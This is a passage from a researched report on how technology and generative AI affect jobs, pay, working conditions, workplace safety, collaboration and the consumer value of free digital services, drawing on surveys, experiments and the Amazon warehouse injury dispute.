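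Effects of this size would matter a great deal to workers, even if they were too small for a survey to detect. The 2.2% of hours that American workers reported saving in mid-2026 is equivalent to the work of 3.5 million people in a workforce of 160 million.

Meng and Chen do not claim that such cuts have happened. Their calculation assumes that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation, and they chose several details of the method after seeing the results. Full conversion is also an extreme case. The Danish workers who spent their saved time on other tasks show one way employers can use it without cutting jobs.

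The Danish study has a milder version of the same problem. About 76% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 41% where employers did nothing. If the 35 extra users per 100 workers each saved 3% of their time, the workplace saved about 1% more of its hours. If all of that time went into job cuts, total hours would fall by 1%, but the study can rule out only effects above 2%. The result for early-career jobs is more precise, and Meng and Chen calculate that at most about a third of the extra time saved can have gone into cutting those jobs.

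Most of the data also predate the AI agents in use in late 2026. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when using AI at work mostly meant asking a chatbot for help, and the ADP records stop in June 2026. Larger time savings would make the effects easier to detect. If AI saved 15% of hours in the example's exposed jobs and 1.5% in the others, full conversion would open a gap of nearly 14%, and the same survey would almost certainly detect it.

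### Pay, job descriptions and freelance work

American pay has changed much less than the hiring of young people. In the payroll data, trends in base salaries differ little by age or AI exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure, while starting salaries for older recruits grew slightly faster in exposed jobs.

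Salaries are an incomplete measure of AI's effect on pay. The ADP figures leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI is most likely to affect. A hiring freeze can also keep a firm's average pay up, because the remaining employees are more experienced. People who never get hired do not appear in pay data, so young people could have lost income even if salaries are flat.

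Government records show slightly worse results. Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew a little more slowly in the most exposed industries than in other industries. Meng and Chen estimated that new recruits who stayed at least a full quarter earned about 3% less in their comparison, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay may rise even as the number of jobs falls. Pay may fall if AI instead takes over the expert parts, because more people can then do the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that their findings could reflect these two effects offsetting each other, or employers being slow to change salaries.

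The tasks within a job can also change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to AI. The average advertised job became less exposed. About 52% of the decline from late 2023 onward came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and about 39% came from employers listing fewer tasks that AI could do when they advertised the same kind of job. Most of the rest came from the two changes happening together.

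Employers may be changing what jobs involve, which is a problem for studies that give each occupation a fixed AI exposure score. But average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to explain all of the decline since then. Job advertisements are also becoming a less reliable guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

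Some of the clearest evidence of lost income comes from freelancers. A company can stop placing orders with a freelance translator, but to spend less on an employed one it has to cut her salary or dismiss her. Wang and colleagues report that studies of online freelance markets generally find that generative AI reduced demand or earnings for work that is easy to automate, such as writing and translation. The studies they cite date from 2023 to 2025 and cover particular kinds of online work, so they don't show what has happened to freelancers as a whole, or what happened later to those who lost work.

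## Has technology made working conditions worse?

Technology has made a lot of physical work safer, but it has also made some jobs faster, more repetitive and more closely watched. The evidence does not show that it has made working conditions worse overall, though the answer depends on which conditions are counted.

Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, divides job quality into seven parts in its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026): earnings, prospects, skills and discretion (how far people can decide how to do their work), working time, work intensity, the social environment, and the physical environment. Monitoring also matters, as does the feeling that the work is worth doing.

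One technology can improve some working conditions and worsen others. A robot that brings shelves to a warehouse worker saves her miles of walking, but it also lets her employer expect her to handle more items an hour, which may make her wrist sore. Whether her job has improved depends on how much each of these changes matters to her. Any overall score for job quality therefore depends on someone's judgement about how much each condition matters.

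### Long-run surveys

Working hours and physical conditions in Europe have mostly improved. Eurofound's *Good news on job quality for expanding European workforce*, based on a 2024 survey of 36,644 people in 35 countries, reports that the share of employees working more than 48 hours a week has fallen from 19% to 11% since 2005. Eurofound also found that most physical risks have become less common, although exposure to high temperatures, chemicals and infectious materials has increased. More than 80% of workers find their work useful.

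Eurofound found that work intensity was getting worse for women and better for men. Software that sped up all work would have affected both, but men and women tend to do different jobs, so technology could still have intensified some of the jobs that women mostly do.

British workers now have less control over how they work. Gallie reports that employees' ability to make decisions about their immediate tasks declined between 2012 and 2017 and fell further by 2024. Green, Felstead and colleagues also found, in *Work Intensity in Britain*, that the share of workers whose jobs required very high speed for most or all of the time rose by 4 points between 2012 and 2017, to 31%. But fewer men now say their work puts their health or safety at risk. According to WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*, the share fell from 38% in 2001 to 21% in 2024, while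 the share of women who said so stayed at 22%.

These trends can't show how technology affected working conditions. Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that 94% of British workers used computers or automated equipment in 2024, so there are few non-users to compare them with. Some of the improvement in safety may also come from people moving out of dangerous industries. Generative AI, at least, cannot have started the loss of control, which began years before ChatGPT.

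In the United States, private employers reported 2.4 million injuries and illnesses in 2025, the fewest since the series began in 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). This is weak evidence about technology's effect on workplace safety, because about half of the fall from 2024 was in illnesses, mostly respiratory ones. Cases also fell 5.5% in warehousing but rose 11.4% among couriers, though both industries depend on online shopping.

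### Robots in factories

Industrial robots seem to have prevented many injuries. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) combined injury records from American workplaces for 2005–2011 with estimates of each local area's exposure to robots. An extra 1.34 robots per thousand workers, which is one standard deviation, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8). The reduction in manufacturing was 1.75.

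The records cover about 80,000 employers a year, mainly in hazardous industries, so the results may not apply to offices or shops. The injury rates are per hour worked, so they don't fall simply because a factory employs fewer people. But when a robot takes over the most dangerous job in a factory, the average rate falls, even if the person who did that job is now unemployed.

Health outside the workplace got worse. The same increase in robots raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse in an area by 10.5% and the number of days of poor mental health people reported by 14.9%. It had no significant effect on suicides. Gihleb and colleagues suspect that lost jobs and the fear of losing them caused this harm.

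Their German results support that explanation. They followed individuals in a long-running survey and estimated exposure to robots from the occupation each person had trained for, a choice most people made long before the robots arrived. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the chance of doing very physical work by 4% and of reporting a disability by 5%. It had no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life. German factory workers mostly kept their jobs when robots arrived, which may be why their mental health did not suffer. But Abeliansky and Beulmann, whom the paper cites, found a decline in mental health using similar German data and a different method.

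### Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse robots have had more mixed effects on safety. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran that compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The researchers used data from more than 140 American sites between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

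Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that kept people off work, such as broken bones) but 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties. These changes would increase total injuries unless severe injuries were initially nearly twice as common as non-severe ones.

Thousands of online posts by Amazon workers suggest why. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as people at traditional sites, and the routine was more repetitive. The difference from factories makes sense because a factory robot usually takes over the physical task itself, whereas these robots took over the walking and heavy lifting and left people to do the picking. Walking between shelves had probably also rested their arms.

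A long-running dispute over Amazon's safety record involves the same two kinds of injury. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, analysed the injury reports that employers must file with the federal safety regulator. The figures below, from its report *Failure to Deliver* (2025), show injuries per 100 full-time workers.

| | Off work | On light duty | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
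| All Amazon sites, 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| All Amazon sites, 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Amazon warehouses, 2024 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Other warehouses, 2024 | about 1.5 | about 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

The coalition counts the first two columns together as "serious" injuries and concludes that Amazon's warehouses had almost twice the serious injury rate of other warehouses (5.9 against 3.0). All of that difference comes from injuries that put people on light duty. Injuries that kept people off work were less common at Amazon than elsewhere.

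Amazon may be better than smaller firms at finding light work for injured people who would otherwise stay at home. That would shift some injuries from the time-off category to the light-duty category without changing how many people got hurt, so it would not explain why the total is so much higher. The light-duty cases are not trivial either, since they involved nearly two months of restricted work on average in 2024.

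Amazon puts more weight on injuries that keep people off work. It says the worldwide rate of such injuries fell 70% in the six years to 2025, while the rate of all recordable injuries fell 43%. In its American warehouses, the rate of recordable injuries fell 16% in 2025. Applying this fall to the figure in the table gives about 5.2 per 100 workers, still well above the 3.7 at other warehouses in 2024.

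The two sides also start from different years. The Strategic Organizing Center finds an improvement of only 10% between 2020 and 2024, but in 2020 Amazon relaxed pressure on production because of the pandemic. Amazon starts from 2019 and reports that its American injury rate fell 28% by 2023.

Amazon compares its warehouses with the average for sites with more than 1,000 employees, which is reasonable because its own average 1,400. But by the coalition's count, Amazon employs 79% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so that average largely reflects Amazon's own warehouses.

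Amazon says that in 2022 injury rates of both kinds were lower at its robotic sites than at its other sites. This conflicts with the study's finding on minor injuries. The robots, or the way Amazon used them, may have improved after 2020. The sites may also differ in ways that a comparison of averages does not account for. Context reports that in a study Amazon commissioned from MIT, 60% of employees who worked with robotics and AI in nine countries expected benefits for their productivity and safety.

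### Software that manages people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, tracking speed or rating performance. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

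These figures are high partly because the definition is so broad. The survey asked about 15 uses, including drawing up work schedules and recording working time, and a tool did not need to use AI or even process the data it collected. A firm with a digital time clock would count. The following figures say more about how closely firms manage people with software:

- More than three-quarters of American managers said their firm used at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool.
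- In the four European countries, 67% of firms used software to monitor workers, but only 35% used it to evaluate them.
- Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to punish poor performance.

Managers mostly like these tools, and 60% said the software had improved their decisions. But nearly two-thirds of managers who used it had at least one concern about it, and 27% thought it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

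Workers' own answers are less favourable. According to TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, the full OECD report cites worker surveys that link algorithmic management to heavier workloads, more stress, lower job satisfaction and less trust. A study of Swedish warehouse workers published by FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, found that the more their work was controlled by algorithms, the less autonomy and trust they reported and the heavier their workload was.

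The link with general wellbeing looks weaker. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* used data on more than 8,000 EU employees and found that those who worked with AI systems, automated task allocation or tracking had slightly lower life satisfaction and felt slightly less financially secure. It did not find support for its theory that the technology harmed people by making them feel threatened.

In China, manufacturing workers who used AI in 2018 had better mental health than those who did not, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers*. Better working environments seem to explain part of the difference, and low-skilled workers benefited most. Workers who used AI also worked more overtime, though this did not seem to affect their mental health.

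Differences between workplaces could account for any of these results. Firms that track their staff closely may already have been stressful places to work, while the Chinese factories that could afford AI may already have been better employers. "AI" also covers very different uses, such as removing an unpleasant task in a factory or directing where warehouse workers walk next.

### Does generative AI make work more intense?

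The evidence that generative AI intensifies work comes mainly from one company. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology firm with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed people at work two days a week and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

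They reported their initial findings in *Harvard Business Review*. They found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to (quoted in disassociated, *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken*, 2026). Some wrote code by hand while AI wrote an alternative version, and others ran several agents at once or revived tasks they had long put off. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes these observations, has noticed the same effect in his own work and finds the extra productivity exhausting.

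Work can become more intense without longer hours. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours a day on routine drafting and four on difficult judgements. AI halves the drafting time, and she spends the two hours saved on more of the difficult judgements. She still works eight hours, but the demanding part has grown from half of her day to three-quarters.

The Berkeley study has no comparison group, and the one small technology company it covered may have had other reasons to push people harder in 2025. But the much larger Danish survey found similar behaviour, with most chatbot users putting the time they saved into more work. The survey does not show whether their days became more tiring.

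American workers who use AI more are, if anything, slightly more satisfied with their lives. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* analysed a 2026 survey of employed adults, about half of whom used AI for none of the work tasks it listed. For each standard deviation increase in the number of tasks people used AI for, life satisfaction was 0.10 standard deviations higher, roughly the difference between the 50th and 54th percentiles. The link was about the same size after adjusting for income, education, occupation and working from home.

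Cheerful or ambitious people may be quicker to try AI, so this does not show that AI made anyone happier. It also does not contradict the Berkeley study, because people can find a job more tiring and still be satisfied with their lives, especially if they chose the extra work.

### The tool, the manager or the workforce?

The same tool can have different effects depending on how an employer divides up the work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared several ways of sharing creative writing between people and AI. More than one saved time, but giving people a passive role in the early creative stage could lower their satisfaction and the quality of the result. Better writers may lose more from this arrangement. A company could therefore make its writers' jobs duller by asking them to tidy up AI drafts, while another uses the same software to help its writers develop their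 own ideas.

Amazon came close to testing this in 2020, when it temporarily gave warehouse workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed targets. An internal study, Project Soteria, found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Company leaders refused, saying this might harm productivity. The account comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), which the committee's majority staff wrote under chairman Bernie Sanders.

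A second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, before the risk of lower-back injury increased. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says Amazon never enforced this limit because of the possible effect on "customer experience".

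Amazon disputes nearly all of this. It says its economists found flaws in Soteria's methods, and that a trial of enforced breaks under Elderwand did not work. It also cites a Washington state judge who ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal and is a serious point in the company's favour, but it does not prove that there is no hazard.

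Amazon also makes a weaker argument, that speed isn't causing injuries because injuries fell as deliveries got faster. The company itself attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so delivery times are a poor measure of how fast its pickers have to work.

The pandemic makes Soteria's results hard to interpret, because so much else about the warehouses changed in 2020. Amazon's injury rate rose from 6.6 to 7.9 per 100 workers in 2021, and renewed pressure on production is one possible reason.

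Busy periods allow a comparison of the same machines under different pressure. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon in the week of its 2024 Prime Day sale, compared with 770 the week before. These are totals, not rates, so some of the increase reflects extra hours. The comparison of warehouses with and without robots is more useful here, because both kinds have to cope with Prime Day. In that comparison, the increase in minor injuries at robotic sites was especially sharp in busy periods, which suggests that the harm depends on the pace at which people work with the robots as well as on the robots themselves.

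How much difference workers' influence makes is less clear. TUAC reports that in the Nordic countries, algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions and help introduce the software. The different effects of robots in the United States and Germany fit this too, since German works councils may have helped people keep their jobs. But Germany and the Nordic countries also have more generous welfare states, and union influence did not prevent the problems in warehouses in Sweden, one of the most unionised countries in the world.

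Firms may also overstate how much they consult workers. Almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management, but TUAC notes that they mainly consulted managers. Thomas Kochan, a professor of industrial relations at MIT, argues in a passage quoted by OnLabor that firms get the best returns when they design technology and jobs together, instead of choosing the technology first and considering workers afterwards. In a warehouse, that would mean agreeing on pick rates and task rotation before installing robots.

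## Has technology made it harder to work together?

Digital tools have made colleagues easier to reach and to interrupt. Fully remote work narrowed the range of people employees worked with at one large company, but two optional days a week at home did no visible harm at another. Generative AI saves its users time on e-mail and can do part of a teammate's job. It is less clear whether it helps their colleagues, because most studies measure only its effects on the person using it.

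Critics say that software meant to help people cooperate has filled the day with messages, meetings and interruptions, and that AI now adds poor work for others to repair. Defenders reply that people can now draw on knowledge they could not reach before, such as a specialist's in another building or country. These claims could both be true of the same tool, because people who can ask questions more easily also send more messages that others have to answer.

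### Messages and meetings

The most quoted figures come from Microsoft, which reported in 2025 that the average worker receives 117 e-mails and 153 chat messages a day and is interrupted every two minutes. Microsoft based these figures on records of how customers use its office software.

The two-minute figure is misleading. According to Microsoft's notes on method, it covers only the fifth of users who receive the most e-mails, chats and meeting invitations, about 275 a day. It also counts everything that arrives as an interruption, including messages people leave until later. The e-mail and chat averages add up to 270 a day, close to the 275 for the heaviest fifth, so they may also cover only heavy users.

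The trends are a little more useful. Over a year, chat messages per person rose 6%, e-mails to 20 or more people rose 7%, and one-to-one e-mail threads fell 5%. But Microsoft sells AI as the solution to overload, so it has a reason to make the problem look large.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer picture of the hours involved, although three of the four economists who wrote it work for Microsoft. The study tracked 7,137 people at 66 large firms, all in jobs that rely heavily on office software. Before the experiment began, they spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on e-mail and 5.2 hours in video meetings, which is over 40% of a 40-hour week if none of the time overlapped. The records do not show how much of that time was wasted, because they do not distinguish a vital question from a needless reply to everyone.

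Independent evidence comes largely from interviews and is mixed. In *The effects of digitalisation on health and social care work*, professionals said digital messages were a quick way to consult colleagues and interrupted work less than a phone call or a visit. They also found it easier to approach people in other professions, though they met their co-workers less often. In *The magic triangle between bed, office, couch*, people working from home during the pandemic said digital communication made them more hesitant to contact colleagues and made new ones harder to get to know.

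One possible reason for the difference is that, besides gaining the software, the home workers no longer worked in the office. Some people interviewed for *Is working from home the new workplace panacea?* missed being able to walk over to a colleague and get an instant answer, even though they got more done at home than in a noisy open-plan office.

### Remote and hybrid work

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022) studied 61,182 American employees of Microsoft during the first half of 2020. Some had already worked from home before the company sent everyone home in March. The researchers used these employees as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis, to separate the effect of remote work from those of lockdowns, school closures and the rest of the pandemic.

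Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. Someone who had spent 20% of this time with other groups would spend 15%. Employees also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones.

E-mail and chat increased, but total time in meetings and calls fell by 5%. Remote work therefore did not cause the increase in meetings that many people remember from 2020. *How Work From Home Affects Collaboration* (2020), an earlier analysis of Microsoft staff, also found that people spent more time collaborating that spring mainly for reasons other than remote work.

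*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reported a much more favourable result from a randomised trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company where Liang works. The trial covered 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance. For six months from August 2021, those born on odd-numbered days could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others worked in the office all week.

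The option reduced the share of people who quit from 7.2% to 4.8%. Performance reviews over the next two years were the same in both groups, and the estimates rule out an average difference of more than about 0.15 of a grade on a five-grade scale. Programmers in both groups wrote about the same amount of code. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

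According to IBJ, an earlier version of the study found that the hybrid group sent more messages and held more group video calls, even on days in the office. More digital communication evidently does not always worsen performance.

These findings are compatible with the Microsoft study. Trip.com's staff all shared the office three days a week, and those with the option to work from home used it on only about half of the permitted days, while Microsoft's employees were all at home every day. The studies also measured different things, and a programmer can write the same amount of code and get the same performance review while hearing much less from other parts of the company. Yang and colleagues did not measure performance, and they warn that effects on innovation could take years to show.

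The trial may also have missed problems that affected both groups. Trip.com assigned people by birthday, so members of the same team could be in different groups, and one person's Friday at home could have slowed down a colleague in the office. This is plausible because at Microsoft, many of the effects of remote work came as much from having remote colleagues as from being remote oneself.

Bloom and colleagues are not sure that their results apply to people who come in one day a week or less. The hybrid result may also depend on fixed office days. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* points out that hybrid work offers the best of both worlds for collaboration only if people can be in the office at the same time as their key colleagues.

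### AI as an assistant and as a teammate

Dillon and colleagues' experiment tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into e-mail, documents and video meetings (a different product from GitHub Copilot, which writes code). Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms gave it to half of the workers at random. Those workers spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on e-mail. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

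Copilot users replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly. Some of the time saved on e-mail may come from how the researchers measured it. An e-mail session continued until 15 minutes passed without the person opening another e-mail, so someone who checked the inbox every ten minutes would appear to be on e-mail all day. Copilot users dealt with e-mail in fewer, more concentrated blocks, which would reduce the measured time even if they spent as long reading. The change was still valuable to them because it gave them almost four more hours a week in stretches of at least half an hour without e-mail.

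Time in meetings did not change, although meetings were where people used Copilot most. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found significant increases in meeting time at about as many firms as significant decreases. Dillon and colleagues suggest this is because people can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Even so, documents with several authors seemed to take about 25% less time to finish, or about nine days instead of twelve.

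The experiment could not show whether Copilot made e-mail better or worse for recipients. The researchers could see how long people spent on e-mail but not what they wrote, and longer or vaguer messages would have taken up more of their colleagues' time in both groups.

A second experiment tested whether AI could replace a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble a day to develop product ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

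| | Quality, compared with working alone without AI | Average length | Chance of a top-tenth proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | – | 381 words | 6% |
| Pair, without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 412 words | 10% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 886 words | 8% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 925 words | 15% |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move the median proposal by someone working alone without AI to about the 64th percentile of that group. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, with half the labour. Adding a human partner to someone with AI barely raised average quality. A partner may have helped to produce exceptional ideas, though the difference between 8% and 15% could be due to chance.

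AI also provided one of the usual benefits of mixed teams. Researchers working without it proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed marketable ones, but when they used AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. This is the best evidence here for the view that these tools spread knowledge across a company, and it contrasts with the narrower networks that Yang and colleagues found.

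But people using AI were worse at choosing between ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with 37% for people who had AI. The AI users' ideas were good enough to make up for this. The AI groups had received an hour's training in using the tool. A one-day workshop also can't show what a company loses if its researchers and marketers stop talking to each other.

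In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recorded the conversations of 2,234 people recruited online, who spent 40 minutes making advertisements with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, without being told which. People with an AI partner made 50% more advertisements each. Their advertisements had better text but worse images, and were more alike. When the researchers ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

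The 50% gain is per person. The totals imply that a human pair made nearly eight advertisements and a person with AI nearly six, so the human pair still produced more overall. Because the experiment had no one working alone, it cannot show how much of the gain came from AI helping and how much from human partners slowing each other down.

Social and emotional messages made up a larger share of conversation in human pairs than in human-AI pairs. More of this talk was associated with higher productivity in human pairs but lower productivity in human-AI pairs. The participants were strangers working on a short task, though, and colleagues who will work together for years have more reason to build trust.

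### Work that the reader has to finish

A tool can save the sender time while costing the receivers more. Suppose an analyst writes a report for five colleagues:

1. Without AI, she spends 60 minutes writing it and each colleague spends 10 minutes reading it. The total is 110 minutes.
2. With AI, she spends 15 minutes, but the report is longer and vaguer, so each colleague needs 20 minutes to understand and check it. The total is 115 minutes.

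The analyst has saved 45 minutes, but the group as a whole has lost five. With four readers instead of five, the group would have gained five minutes, and with one reader it would have gained 35. The analyst saves time in every case, so she cannot tell from her own experience when the group starts to lose it.

The same arithmetic applies to older software. An e-mail that takes one minute to write takes up ten minutes of other people's time if 20 recipients each spend 30 seconds on it. Recipients can also save time, for example when a colleague spends an extra ten minutes making a document clear, or when AI accurately summarises a long e-mail thread.

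In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University gave the name "workslop" to low-quality AI output, such as memos and reports, that looks polished but lacks substance (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*, 41% of 1,150 full-time American workers said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took almost two hours to deal with.

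The reported cost was $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 41% who received workslop, which makes the average across all staff about $76 a month. That is about two hours' pay for someone earning $40 an hour. American workers as a whole report that AI saves them about 2% of their hours, or roughly three hours a month, and desk workers probably save more. So even if the survey's estimates are right, they do not show that AI wastes more time than it saves.

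There are good reasons to doubt the BetterUp survey's findings. Recipients were guessing whether a colleague had used AI, and people are bad at estimating how long they spend on tasks. The survey also has no earlier figure for comparison, and offices produced plenty of empty memos before ChatGPT. BetterUp has a commercial interest too, because it advertises its own platform as the solution.

Still, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) found the same complaint among 187 respondents, or 18.9%, who described AI shifting work to the person who receives its output. Labelling the output did not necessarily help, because the reader still had to check it. One respondent objected to drafts that hid that nobody had checked them, while another hated receiving drafts with a note asking the reader to verify them.

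Executives have started to complain too. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, objected to people passing unreviewed AI output to colleagues. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, blame management more than the technology, though two of the three work for the company selling the remedy. Their explanation fits the analyst's case, because a manager can require her to check a report before sending it.

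Careless use of AI can also damage trust, which slows later cooperation. About half of the people in the workslop survey thought less of the sender's creativity, ability or reliability, according to Fortune (2025). But some of the distrust is unrelated to the quality of the work. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the work itself. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. A gap that large gives people a strong reason to hide their use of AI, which would leave colleagues unsure what to check.

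### Asking colleagues and learning from them

AI could answer many of the questions that junior staff now ask experienced colleagues. If asking a question saves a junior employee half an hour and takes ten minutes of a senior colleague's time, the firm benefits, but it benefits more, at least that day, if AI gives her a correct answer instead. Relying on AI may do harm later if the colleague would also have explained why the question mattered or noticed that the junior employee was struggling.

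There is little direct evidence on whether workers now ask each other fewer questions. One respondent in the 2026 study of co-workers complained about colleagues who answer questions by pasting in an AI reply, and advised them to "assume I've already asked the AI". If many people ask an AI first, colleagues may receive fewer but harder questions, though one remark can't show how common this is.

The Procter & Gamble experiment shows why people might stop asking colleagues for help. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, working with a partner but without AI hardly improved their proposals, while working alone with AI raised quality by 0.32 standard deviations. The customer-support assistant described earlier also helped novices most. For inexperienced workers, AI may be more helpful than a colleague as well as more convenient.

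Neither result shows whether these workers learned more or less with AI, because the researchers measured their work while they had access to it. A junior who produces a good proposal with AI may have learned how an expert thinks, or may have just copied the AI's output. To find out, researchers would need to test people months later without AI and compare them with others who had learned from colleagues.

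Bloom and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that fully remote work can hold back employees' development and promotion. Trip.com excluded interns and new recruits on probation from its trial of hybrid work because it considered learning and mentoring in the office particularly important for them. The trial's reassuring results therefore do not cover these employees, who have the most to learn from their colleagues.

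## What do productivity and wage figures leave out?

Productivity and wage statistics leave out much of what people gain from free digital services and some of the harm that technology does. Counting these gains would raise measured living standards, but it would do much less to close the gap between productivity and typical pay, because measured productivity would rise too.

### Goods without a price

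Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, values goods and services at the prices people pay for them. A free service therefore adds nothing directly to GDP or to output per hour, however many people use it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, note that these figures can fall while consumers benefit when a free product replaces one that people used to buy. If a driver stops buying a $30 road atlas and uses a free map on the phone she already owns, she has a better map, but measured spending on maps falls by $30.

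Advertising pays for many free services, though not Wikipedia, and it shows up in GDP. But advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, which is a poor guide to how much those people value the page it appears on.

Economists measure these gains as consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. In an example from *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019), someone who would pay $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30. If a service is free, all the value people get from it is surplus.

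To estimate that value, the three economists asked each person whether they would give up the service for a certain time in return for a certain sum. The sum varied from person to person, so the answers show how many users would keep the service at each price. In the Facebook experiment, the researchers put one in every 200 choices into effect and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off the site for a month. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that the value fell.

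### What generative AI is worth to its users

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson later estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the main companies selling it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes both figures from their newspaper article. Slides by Collis give the survey answers behind the estimate.

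| Payment offered for a month without AI | Users who would keep AI | Added to the average valuation by this step |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.8 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.1 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.9 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.8 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.3 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.6 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.6 |

The average user's valuation is the area under the curve that these answers trace out. The last column, calculated from the answers, splits that area into steps:

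1. Between $150 and $400, the share who would keep AI falls from 27.5% to 12.2%, averaging about 20%. That range adds 20% of $250, or about $50, to the average.
2. The ranges below $150 add about $48 in the same way, if nobody would give up AI for nothing. The average is therefore $98 a month.
3. Multiplying $98 by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives $97 billion a year.

The gains are extremely uneven. On these figures, the 27.5% of users who would refuse $150 to give up AI for a month account for more than nine-tenths of the total gain, while 44% of users would give it up for $1.

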